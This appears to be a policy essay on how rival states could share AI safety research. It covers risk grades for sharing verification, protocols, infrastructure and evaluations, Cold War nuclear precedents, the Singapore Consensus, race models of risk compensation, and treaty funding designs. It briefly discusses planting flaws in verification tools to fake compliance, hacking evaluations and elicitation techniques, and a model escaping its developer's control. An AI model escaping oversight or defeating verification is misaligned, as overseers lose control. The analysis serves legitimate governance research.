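Bucknall and colleagues consider how the four risks apply to verification methods, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification here means checking a claim about an AI system or the hardware behind it, and protocols are written procedures and best practices.

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Helps a rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
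|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |

They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but stress that this is no reason to avoid the harder two.

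These grades are the expert judgement of twenty-two authors from universities and research institutes, who reasoned about how each kind of work proceeds and gave examples. They did not count past leaks, run an experiment or use a repeatable scoring rule. No grade is higher than moderate. That may be right, but the authors wrote the paper to help governments cooperate safely, and a panel of counterintelligence officers might well have judged the same work riskier.

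The grades also cover only the risks, since Bucknall and colleagues leave the specific benefits of each area to later research. A common form for reporting AI accidents would get good grades on all four risks but might prevent few accidents. A joint test for dangerous abilities could be far more useful, despite its worse grades. A treaty that funded only the safest areas to share could therefore produce an uncontroversial programme with very little effect.

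### Verification and protocols

Verification reveals less than other research because the parties can agree beforehand what anyone will learn. An outside expert trying to find out what data a developer used to train a model may have to examine the model closely, and could learn a great deal about how it works. If the developer instead hands over a dataset and claims to have trained the model on it, the expert only has to confirm or refute the claim. Measuring how much computing power a training run used is similar, and a better way of measuring it won't make anyone's model more capable.

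One exception is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. One branch of it, model checking, could reveal properties of a system that its own developers had not known about. Bucknall and colleagues describe these methods as badly underdeveloped for language models. They pose little risk today partly because there is not yet much to share.

Hardware is a bigger worry because engineers may need detailed knowledge of each side's existing chips to build one that reports what it is running. An inspector who enters a data centre to count processors will also see the locks and cameras. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem by allowing only certified sensors with a set resolution on its flights. The observed country may also inspect the aircraft before takeoff or supply its own. Under an AI agreement, the host state could likewise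 supply the measuring device, and the visitors could certify it before use. Some engineers are also working on chip-based checks that do not depend on the details of the chip, which would leave less to disclose.

A rival that helps build a verification tool could also plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying large rewards to people who find flaws. This should catch many mistakes and some sabotage. It is weaker against a government, because an intelligence service that finds a useful flaw may prefer to keep it secret, whatever the reward. Publishing the code also can't prove that a factory built the chip as designed. Each side would still need its own experts to check the code line by line and test samples of the hardware.

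Protocols get the best grades because they mostly record what everyone in the field already knows. Many frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for dangerous abilities and respond to any they find. A research academy under China's industry ministry has released voluntary safety commitments, which 17 companies signed in the first round. Officials from both countries could compare these documents without either side revealing anything new. They could also agree on what counts as an AI incident, so that national reports would be comparable.

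Some protocols are more sensitive, such as the standards Bucknall and colleagues include for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. States could agree on general requirements and on ways for an outsider to confirm that developers meet them, while each developer kept its actual defences secret. Countries have long shared cryptographic standards in much the same way, building their own systems to meet them. But states would have to avoid discussing particular weaknesses in existing defences, the topic security engineers would find most useful.

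The "minimal" grade for harm may slightly understate the risk here. It rests on nobody having to handle an AI system to draft a protocol. But Bucknall and colleagues also report that states and companies use standard-setting to favour themselves, sometimes at others' expense. They regard Chinese misuse of the process as the exception, and everyone hurt by a biased standard can at least see the bias.

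### Infrastructure

Infrastructure covers everything outside an AI system that helps people do safety research, from computing clusters to software. The risks of sharing it vary so much that a single grade means little. Inspect, from the UK institute, and Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, are software frameworks for running tests. Sharing tools like these probably reveals nothing about national systems, and it makes results from different countries easier to compare.

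A shared computing cluster is far riskier, since people can use it to train almost anything. In its defence, Bucknall and colleagues argue that a state trying to build something dangerous would be easier to catch on a cluster that all the partners run together than it would be at home. For that to hold, the partners need records of the cluster's use that no single member can alter. They could also test verification tools on the cluster and practise using them on machines that hold none of their own secrets.

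### A shared test of false answers and a shared test of hacking

Evaluations vary just as widely in what they give away. Two rival governments might each ask their AI safety institute to build a test with the other's.

In the first project, the institutes test how often models give false or biased answers. Each contributes questions in its own languages, and both benefit because neither has the staff to write good questions in all the languages. They exchange the full set, run it on whatever models they have, and publish the scores. A developer that trains its model to do well on the questions may get a more accurate model or one that has merely learned the test, but neither outcome threatens anyone. The questions contain no secrets, and exchanging them gives a partner little opportunity for sabotage.

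The difficulty with this project is political, and the four risks do not cover it. Two governments may disagree about which statements are false, and a question about Taiwan's status could delay the work for months. The institutes could leave such questions out, but the test would then skip some of the subjects on which models are most likely to mislead people.

In the second project, the institutes test how well models can break into computer systems. The most useful targets resemble networks that a country depends on, so a good test reveals something about those networks to the partner. If a model finds a real flaw that nobody has repaired, the test has also produced a weapon. This danger has grown since Bucknall and colleagues published their framework in April 2025. More than 100 scientists and officials who met in Singapore in 2026 reported that new models had raised the number of real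 flaws people find in some critical software by over 1,000%.

Next the institutes need elicitation techniques, which make tests more accurate but also make the model more dangerous. They are also easy to copy. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Testers use the instruction, and some developers now build it into their products. A similar technique for hacking tasks might fit on a page. Once one institute had shared it, it could not be withdrawn, and the other country's military could try it on its own models the next day.

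The scores are also useful to a rival. A team trying to build a hacking model needs to know whether each change has helped, and a carefully designed test with a numerical score can show this. Both governments fear a developer that works to raise its score on such a test, whereas in the first project such a developer is at worst a nuisance.

If the institutes then run the test together, they may also have to give each other access to their testing systems and to the models. Either could tamper with what it is given, though Bucknall and colleagues think undetected tampering is unlikely. Using an open-weight model, which anyone can download, avoids exposing a company's private model. The targets and instructions would remain just as sensitive, perhaps more so, because anyone could apply them to the same model.

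The simplest precaution is to withhold the hazardous part. The institutes could exchange scores, the number of attempts and a list of the tools the model had, while each kept its own targets and instructions secret. This makes their comparisons less accurate. If one institute gets a 40% success rate on a model and the other gets 25%, neither can tell whether the first used better instructions or easier targets. The scientists in Singapore asked that evaluation reports document how testers drew out a model's abilities. For a cyber test between rivals, this conflicts with keeping the method secret.

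Secure test environments may ease the conflict. One version uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer loads the model, the tester loads the questions, and only the agreed result comes out. Andrew Trask and colleagues described an early version in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (2024), and Bucknall and colleagues take it as a sign that testers can keep their data private. Developers have still installed far less than engineers could build. Rivals would also have to trust whoever made the processor, which is hard if the maker is an American company and the tester works for the Chinese government. And an enclave doesn't hide the score, from which both sides learn how good a model is at hacking.

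A list of permitted research areas would therefore be too crude for a treaty. "Evaluations" includes a project that rivals could start immediately and one that close allies would hesitate over. Reviewers would have to look at each project separately, and within it consider the questions, instructions, scores and access to models one by one.

### What the nuclear cases show

During the Cold War, two states with far more to hide than most AI laboratories shared safety and verification technology. Bucknall and colleagues cite two examples of this.

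The first is the American decision to share the early designs of Permissive Action Links, the locks on nuclear weapons. The example comes from Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), a study of when states pass nuclear safety technology to others. Sharing them was easier because the early locks were simple and because both governments could see they were better off if neither had an accident that might start a war.

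Rivals probably share a similar interest in reducing some AI risks. No government wants a rival's model to escape its developer's control, though a rival with safer technology might take greater risks. But AI safety work that gives away as little as the locks did is harder to find. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, but training on human feedback, one of the best-known AI safety methods, made models more useful as well as safer. It is also simple to explain, so a method's simplicity does not ensure that sharing it gives little away. The AI work most like the locks adds a barrier without changing the rest of the system, as methods of protecting model weights from theft might.

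The second case, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, required much closer contact. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but had not ratified it. Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan all maintained that existing remote instruments could not show for certain whether a Soviet test exceeded the limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Moscow preferred to measure the shaking of the ground, as scientists do with earthquakes. Washington wanted to use its own method, CORRTEX, which required an electrical cable within 10 or 15 yards of the explosion (Los Angeles Times, 1987), so foreign technicians would have to work right beside the bomb's shaft.

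The two governments settled the argument by trying both methods. At the Washington summit in December 1987, they agreed to explode a device at each country's test site with the other side's scientists present. The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988 and the one near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. A statement from the day of the Nevada explosion (Reagan Library, 1988) gives the purpose as helping the two sides agree on effective verification for the 1974 treaty. Each team brought its own equipment to both sites, which gave two sets of measurements of each blast to compare. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* credits this comparison with making the verification protocol, and therefore ratification, possible. The treaty came into force in 1990, 16 years after it was signed.

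Both sides gave something away. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, sat in the Nevada control room with seven leading Soviet nuclear scientists and worried that the bomb would fail in front of them. Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons Is More Important Than Ever* reports that he wondered what a failure would do to the American deterrent. The Soviets let American military transports fly thousands of miles across their territory and invited the Americans to bring their own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk. American participants said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* that they were surprised at how well the technical teams worked together. The Nevada test cost $25 million, and its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitors.

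According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, Russians and Americans agree that the experiment also began the cooperation between their nuclear weapons scientists. One participant recalled that the teams built trust step by step and called the work the key to all their later projects.

Neither government had to trust the other's instruments, because each could bring its own and compare the readings. That lesson carries over fairly well to AI, since two countries could use separate tools to measure the same training run at a data centre and then explain any difference. It also helped that the parties wanted to measure a single number against a limit they had already agreed. Computing power comes close to that, which fits the low grades for verification, but there is no agreed unit for dangerous capability.

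Other conditions of the experiment are missing for AI. The two governments owned the bombs and the test sites, but private companies own most frontier models and the buildings that house them, so a government cannot simply invite a rival's scientists in. AI hardware also changes quickly, unlike the physics of an explosion, so a method that worked on one generation of chips would need checking on the next. Relations between Washington and Moscow were already improving, and at the same summit the leaders signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles, so it is hard to know how much of the later trust came from the experiment.

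Both cases also succeeded, which is why writers on AI cite them. They show that bitter rivals can share sensitive safety work, but because they were chosen for their success, they can't show how often such attempts fail or leak.

### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists from rival countries have gone further than their governments in agreeing on what AI safety research to do. The broadest statement of that agreement is probably the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which updates a first version from 2025. Singapore held a conference for more than 100 people from 13 countries on 18 and 19 May 2026. The organisers drafted the text from the International AI Safety Report and other lists of research priorities, sent it to a steering committee and everyone at the conference, and revised it over several rounds of written and in-person comments. The final version came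 out in July.

The steering committee had 14 members, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen from China. Contributors came from American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Chinese ones such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. People from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes also took part, as did someone from the EU's AI Office. No contributor is listed with a US government affiliation. Most contributors took part as scientists, so the result does not commit their governments to anything.

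The contributors use the phrase "areas of mutual interest" for research and information that developers can share at little cost to themselves. They compare it to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but exchange safety information. The areas they mark include:

- thresholds for when a risk becomes unacceptable
- filters that keep child abuse images and weapons instructions out of training data
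- ways of managing the risks of open-weight models, which cross borders and which nobody can recall
- systems for reporting incidents
- standards for identifying AI agents, meaning systems that act with little supervision, and for how they communicate
- hardware that lets a state prove it is keeping an agreement without exposing company secrets

Much of this list falls in the half of the Bucknall framework where cooperation is easier. Thresholds, incident reports and agent standards are protocols, and the hardware is a form of verification.

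Data filters are a harder case because a filter for weapons instructions has to recognise them. A detailed filter could help someone search for the documents it is meant to remove, and the list of what it blocks would show a rival what a government's experts consider most dangerous. States could limit the problem by sharing a coarse filter that also removes much harmless biology, and keeping the precise version at home. The contributors reason that filters are easy to share and that no developer gains from having such material in its training data, and they have some evidence that filtering works. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that removing text about biological hazards from a model's training data made it more than ten times as resistant to relearning that knowledge as models treated after training.

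The contributors go further than Bucknall and colleagues on evaluations. They cite the framework to support the claim that certain risk evaluations are suitable for sharing, and they describe better tests of dangerous capabilities as a shared global interest. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations one of the harder areas and are most cautious about tests of dangerous capabilities. The two positions are compatible if "certain" means tests like the one for false answers. A shared interest in better tests doesn't imply an interest in sharing them, since everyone can want good cyber tests and still not want to show their own to a rival.

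The citation is also weaker support for the framework than it looks. At least four people, Bengio, Ben Bucknall, Sören Mindermann and Fazl Barez, worked on both the citing paper and the Consensus, and citing the ratings does not test them. Security reviewers in two rival countries could test the ratings by independently ranking the same ten project proposals and comparing the results. A slower test would be to record what leaked from joint projects, though governments that discovered a leak might not publish it.

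A laboratory gives away very little by agreeing on priorities. A company's researcher can sincerely endorse harder cyber tests as an urgent goal while the company keeps its own tests private. Contributors to the Consensus acknowledge that they do not all agree on how to rank the goals, and it does not commit anyone to release a dataset, repeat another laboratory's experiment or pay for a joint one. A companion report on AI agents comes closer to real exchange because it gathers working practices from developers in several countries, such as giving an agent only the access it needs for a task. Companies were willing to describe these practices to competitors, and describing a practice gives away much less than sharing test results that show where it fails.

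## Whether shared safety knowledge lowers risk: what race models show

Sharing a safety method might not make either of two rival AI developers safer, even if it gives away nothing else. Each developer can keep its old pace and enjoy the lower risk, or it can use the extra safety margin to move faster or deploy something more dangerous. The second response is called risk compensation. It differs from a capability externality because the method itself adds no capability, and the extra danger comes from developers' choices. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, risk compensation usually cancels only part of the benefit of seatbelts and bicycle helmets, but competition between AI companies could cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough.

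### Risk per unit of speed

A simple formula shows how strong the response has to be. Let v be the speed of AI development, and let r be the yearly risk of catastrophe that each unit of speed adds. The total yearly risk R is then

R = r × v

Suppose r is 2% and v is 1, so R is 2%. Sharing a safety method halves r to 1%. If developers respond by moving 1.5 times as fast, R falls to 1% × 1.5, or 1.5%. If they move 2.5 times as fast, R rises to 2.5%. Sharing the method lowers total risk only if developers less than double their speed.

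The formula is an illustration and is a good approximation only for small risks. For large ones, r × v can exceed 100%. The more exact method adds up the hazard (the rate at which a catastrophe occurs) into a total H and calculates the probability as 1 − exp(−H). Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and means a probability of about 11%, close to H. The gap is wider for large risks. If H is 1.39, the probability is 75%, and halving H lowers it only to 50%.

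R is also a yearly figure. If developers are heading for a fixed level of capability, moving twice as fast halves the number of dangerous years and leaves the total risk the same. Speed raises the total risk if it leaves less time for safety work or tempts developers to skip it. Most formal models of AI races are about the temptation to skip safety work.

### A race in which caution costs performance

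*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. In it, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

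A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is better than losing to a successful rival by se, so the expected gain from the cut is εse/μ. The cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the one in n races the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the equilibrium is full safety.

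Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams increases. A larger μ makes the race safer because cutting corners gains little when capability mostly decides who wins. With more information, adding teams can increase safety instead, but lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous.

The model has no term for a shared safety method, but one is easy to add. If a new method halves the performance that a team gives up for each unit of safety, the effect is the same as doubling μ, because skill then counts for twice as much relative to corner-cutting. When two teams with full enmity each know their own capability but not their rival's, and μ starts at 1, sharing the method is still worthwhile because it lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 33%.

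### When a safer technology becomes tempting

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a less reassuring result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models two states competing to be the first to use a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state is at one of three levels of knowledge. In each period, it has some chance of moving up a level and can deploy the most capable version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Deploying the strongest version gives a state a better chance of winning the race, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and can win without any risk of disaster, so waiting is worthwhile if the rival doesn't win first.

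The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and both get −1 in a disaster. Enmity (e) is again between 0 and 1, so even a bitter rival would rather lose than see a disaster. If the race never ends, each side gets a payoff between −e and 0.

Stafford and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, making the strongest version safer raises the chance that the race ends in disaster. Solving their model for two states that are level at the middle stage shows why. With the settings used in their charts, the chance of disaster is about 9% if both states deploy the weaker version. If both deploy the strongest version, the chance is slightly above 25%, which is the danger of using that version once. Now suppose scientists cut that danger to 15% and share the method with both states.

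| Enmity | Choice and chance of disaster before | Choice and chance of disaster after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | weaker version, 9% | strongest version, 16% |
| 0.6 | strongest version, 26% | strongest version, 16% |

The milder rivals had been holding back because the strongest version was too dangerous. Once the danger of a single use falls to 15%, using it becomes worth the risk, and each knows that the other will think so too. The danger would have to fall below about 8% for the breakthrough to leave them better off than they were at the start. The bitter rivals were already using the strongest version, so they get the full benefit. The case for sharing is therefore stronger between enemies than between states that merely compete, although enmity itself never lowers the risk.

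The proof works only if the weaker version is fairly safe and has a moderate chance of winning. Otherwise, the states would have no careful option to abandon. Stafford and colleagues marked their draft as preliminary, and the percentages do not describe any real technology.

Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons. Major militaries have held back from fielding them for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake, and a partial improvement in safety might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough to use. Stafford and colleagues suggest that scientists should sometimes wait to share results until they can reduce the danger substantially, or make a weaker system safer so that states choose it instead. They do not conclude that sharing safety research is generally harmful.

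Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of a related model with one of the same researchers, thinks a net rise in risk is very unlikely in practice. In that model, risk rises overall only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule decides the winner. A more plausible outcome is that competition uses up some or all of the safety benefit. But if companies are already at a "performance boundary", where more performance is too costly to pursue however much risk they accept, safety improvements lower the risk.

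The strength of the objection therefore depends on why developers hold back today. A modest safety improvement might lead them to release a system they now keep off the market because it is dangerous, but it lowers risk if they would have deployed the system anyway. A treaty negotiator cannot use any of these models to determine which case applies to a particular company or state.

### Knowing how close a rival is

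Sharing a safety method changes how dangerous a system is, while sharing information about progress changes what each side believes about its chances of winning, and the effects can be quite different. A treaty could easily do both. For example, two governments that exchange scores from a test of dangerous capabilities learn about a hazard and also about how close they are to each other in the race.

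Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| no capabilities, even its own | 0% | 50% |
| only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, but a team can hardly choose not to know its own. The realistic choice is between the lower two rows, and which is safer depends on how much the teams dislike each other and how much skill matters. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes large risks if the other team is just behind it.

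In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states choose between safety and performance, with almost the same payoffs as before, but the one with the higher performance only has a better chance of winning. If k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub> are their performance levels, the first state wins with probability

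exp(m × k<sub>1</sub>) / [exp(m × k<sub>1</sub>) + exp(m × k<sub>2</sub>)]

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A performance lead of 0.5 gives a 73% chance of winning if m is 2 and more than a 99% chance if m is 10.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then gives a large chance of victory. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. States that reveal their capabilities may find that they are far apart, in which case the one behind stops taking desperate risks, or that they are nearly level, in which case both cut corners to get ahead. The first effect is stronger in less decisive races, so public information is safer than private information there. Public information is more dangerous in very decisive races between enemies, and in the main example given by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the switch comes at a decisiveness of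 m = 6.

In another version of the race model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because part of the benefit of its caution goes to the other side. Members of a shared research fund are similarly tempted to let others pay.

Emery-Xu and colleagues chose two Cold War cases to show how their model works, so the cases don't test it. In the late 1950s American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and they built their own quickly. By 1961, when they learned the truth, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Honest disclosure might have slowed that race. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 sped up the space race by showing Washington its rival's real progress, and the first American satellite followed four months later.

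This suggests that treaty members should share information about their progress early, while nobody knows which research will pay off, and be more careful with it if two hostile rivals are close to a prize that both expect to be decisive. That caution need not extend to safety methods that reveal nothing about who is ahead.

### A 2026 model and a 2026 experiment

Gan's November 2026 model quantifies risk compensation. Three AI companies each decide what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins them all, but finishing earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize. In the starting scenario, the companies devote half of their computing power to capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. The last two figures are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a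 forecasting group, and Gan does not present them as estimates.

Gan then makes each month of safety research 25% more productive. Shared methods could plausibly have this effect, though Gan does not model how the improvement comes about. The companies respond by raising the research share from 50% to 61% and finishing about a month sooner, so the risk falls from 75% to 66%. It would have fallen to 63% if they had kept their old speed. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing offsets 26% to 34% of the safety gain, so the risk still falls overall.

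Sharing capability findings works differently. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But real companies publish late and keep some work private, and the model leaves out foreign rivals, who are a treaty's main concern.

Direct evidence about how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers play a game in which they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at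 least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

In a comparison they had registered in advance, the researchers found no significant difference in unsafe choices between the 60% and 90% groups, although simple risk compensation would predict more at 60%. Unsafe choices looked more common in the 10% group, but in the later rounds that difference was not statistically significant either. A player's general taste for risk did not predict their choices. In a further, unplanned analysis of 338 players, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one, other things being equal. Players who had fallen behind also tended to make unsafe choices more often.

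The result is mild evidence that people don't automatically respond to a safety gain by going faster, and it suggests that seeing a rival cut corners influences them more. It doesn't transfer easily to AI developers, because the players were volunteers in a short game and a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

Fernández Domingos and Han measured choices in a game whose rules made unsafe work faster. The formal models also build in a trade-off between safety and speed or performance. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier race model, careful developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states as a fact that unsafe development is faster and easier. None of this work measures whether a real company sped up after a rival or a government gave it a safety method. Researchers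 could study this by recording when several companies adopted a shared method and whether they then shortened their safety testing or released models sooner.

### Replies to the objection

A treaty can attach rules to the methods it shares. In Gan's model, a common limit on the share of computing power that companies spend on research lengthens the race from 18 months to 69 and lowers the risk from 75% to about 6%, a much larger reduction than better safety research achieves alone. The limit also reduces the harm done when companies respond to better safety research by speeding up. If safety research becomes 25% more productive under the common rule, companies raise their research share only from 0.06% to 0.22%, and the risk still falls from 5.8% to 4.9%. Such small research shares aren't a realistic policy, however, and with a limit that delays the finish by at most a year, the risk is 47%.

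*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leading state shares some discoveries and the lagging state gives up the most dangerous line of work in return. A single cash payment would fail, because the lagging state could take the money and go on racing. A steady supply of knowledge keeps that state strong enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, so both have a reason to honour the deal. When the prize is large, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow. Stafford and Trager compare it to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, whose members have argued for decades about whether suppliers kept their side of the deal.

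Some safety methods also reduce performance so little that nobody gains by skipping them. In the two-team example above, reducing the performance lost to caution lowered the risk because it made cutting corners less rewarding. Better security for a model's weights is probably a method of this kind, since it doesn't make rushing the model any safer. But a company might be more willing to build a dangerous model if it no longer feared theft, so compensation does not disappear entirely.

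Another reply is that the models leave out most of what happens inside a country. Emery-Xu and colleagues represent politics only roughly, by assuming that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do. The other models include no voters who punish a government for an accident and no courts that make a company pay for the harm it causes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems among the factors that can stop competition from reducing safety. A company that expected to pay for accidents would have less reason to respond to a safety gain by moving faster.

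*Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and disputes that racing is in a state's interest at all, partly because it makes rivals more likely to race. If governments came to believe that, they would have less reason to use a safety gain to go faster. But a government that expects voters to blame it for falling behind may treat every safety improvement as a reason to speed up.

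## How joint research could be paid for and run

Economic theory predicts that governments that decide to share some safety work will spend too little on it, because a published safety method is a public good. One country can use it without leaving less for the others, and nobody can keep it from countries that paid nothing.

Suppose a project costs $12 million and is worth $4 million to each of ten countries. No country would pay for it alone, but if all ten split the cost equally, each pays $1.2 million and comes out $2.8 million ahead. A country that refuses to pay while the other nine fund the project comes out $4 million ahead. This is called free riding, and if enough countries try it, the project never starts.

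Some safety research doesn't have this problem, because companies will pay for work that makes their products sell better, as training on human feedback did. They have much less reason to pay for a tool that lets outsiders check their claims, or to repeat a competitor's experiment. A treaty fund would probably add most in those areas, though nobody has measured the shortfall well.

A treaty can make one country's payment depend on the others'. Negotiators could agree that a fund opens only once states owing 70% of the contributions have ratified. A country whose ratification is needed to reach 70% would lose its whole $4 million benefit by staying out. Countries that aren't needed would have no extra reason to join, and a very high threshold would let a single large state block the fund. Members could also keep some benefits for themselves, such as computing time or votes on research priorities.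 Withholding the safety results would punish free riders more, but it would leave their AI systems more dangerous, which would defeat the purpose of the fund.

Members could organise the research in four main ways.

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses projects | Who does the work | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National spending targets | each government, at home | national agencies | domestic researchers | whoever national law says |
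| Common grant fund | members, by formula or gift | a board with expert reviewers | teams that win grants | usually the teams, with a licence for the funders |
| Shared computing cluster | members, in money or chips | a panel that allocates time | visiting teams | usually the teams, often with a duty to publish |
| Joint laboratory | members, by formula | a council and a director | laboratory staff and visitors | the laboratory, with access for members |

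### National spending targets

A treaty could set a spending target that each government meets through its own agencies, reporting its total every year. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese researchers, proposed this kind of target in October 2023. They called for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and for governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

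A spending target needs almost no new institutions, and no parliament has to send money abroad. But rich countries have a poor record of meeting such targets. In 2002 the European Union set a goal of spending 3% of its income on research, and two decades later it was still well short. Only a handful of donors give the 0.7% of national income in foreign aid that the UN General Assembly called for in 1970.

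Governments would also be tempted to relabel existing work. A ministry could count a project on spam filters or brakes for driverless cars as AI safety and meet its target without funding anything new. A treaty could require each government to publish its grants, so that other members could at least challenge the doubtful ones. Even if governments spent the money honestly, they would duplicate each other's work, and a spending target would not help a country with no AI researchers.

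### The ozone fund and the nuclear aid fund

A common fund collects money from its members and awards it to applicants. The most successful treaty precedent is the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. Under Article 10 of the protocol, richer parties pay according to the UN scale of assessments, the formula the General Assembly uses to divide the UN's budget among member states. Their payments must be additional to existing aid and cover poorer parties' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying with the treaty. For example, a refrigerator factory already planning to buy new machines can claim only the added cost of ozone-safe ones.

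A country that wants help prepares a plan, usually with a UN agency or the World Bank. The fund's secretariat checks the costs, and an Executive Committee decides, with seven members from donor countries and seven from recipient countries. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a proposal needs a majority in both groups, so donors can't outvote recipients.

Article 5 recognises that poorer countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" the promised finance and technology. A country that cannot meet its limits because the help was inadequate may notify the secretariat. The parties must then consider the case at their next meeting, and may not start non-compliance proceedings against the country before then. The fund, in turn, pays in instalments and can withhold later ones if a country misses its targets.

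The arrangement has worked well. Under the protocol, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The fund now also helps countries cut hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that the fund has approved first-stage plans in 91 countries for $174.5 million, or about $1.9 million each, and that almost all parties have met their initial targets. The fund is only partly responsible for this success, since chemical companies had substitutes to sell.

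Even with a clear formula for dividing contributions, this fund struggles to raise enough. Members renegotiate its total every three years, starting from an expert panel's estimate of what poorer countries need. For 2027–2029 the panel's range was $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Delegates discussed the panel's first assessment in July 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026)). In November they agreed on $695 million, 41% to 57% of the estimated need. Only $360 million of that is new money, and the other $335 million is carried over, allAfrica reports. The previous total was a record $965 million. In the round before that, members had promised $475 million in new contributions, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022).

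The fund is also an imperfect model for research because it mostly pays people to install technology that already works, such as compressors, whose prices its staff can look up. Nobody knows what it would cost to solve alignment. An AI fund could copy the balanced committee and the payment by instalments, but it would have to choose projects as science funders do, by asking experts which ideas look promising and accepting that many will fail.

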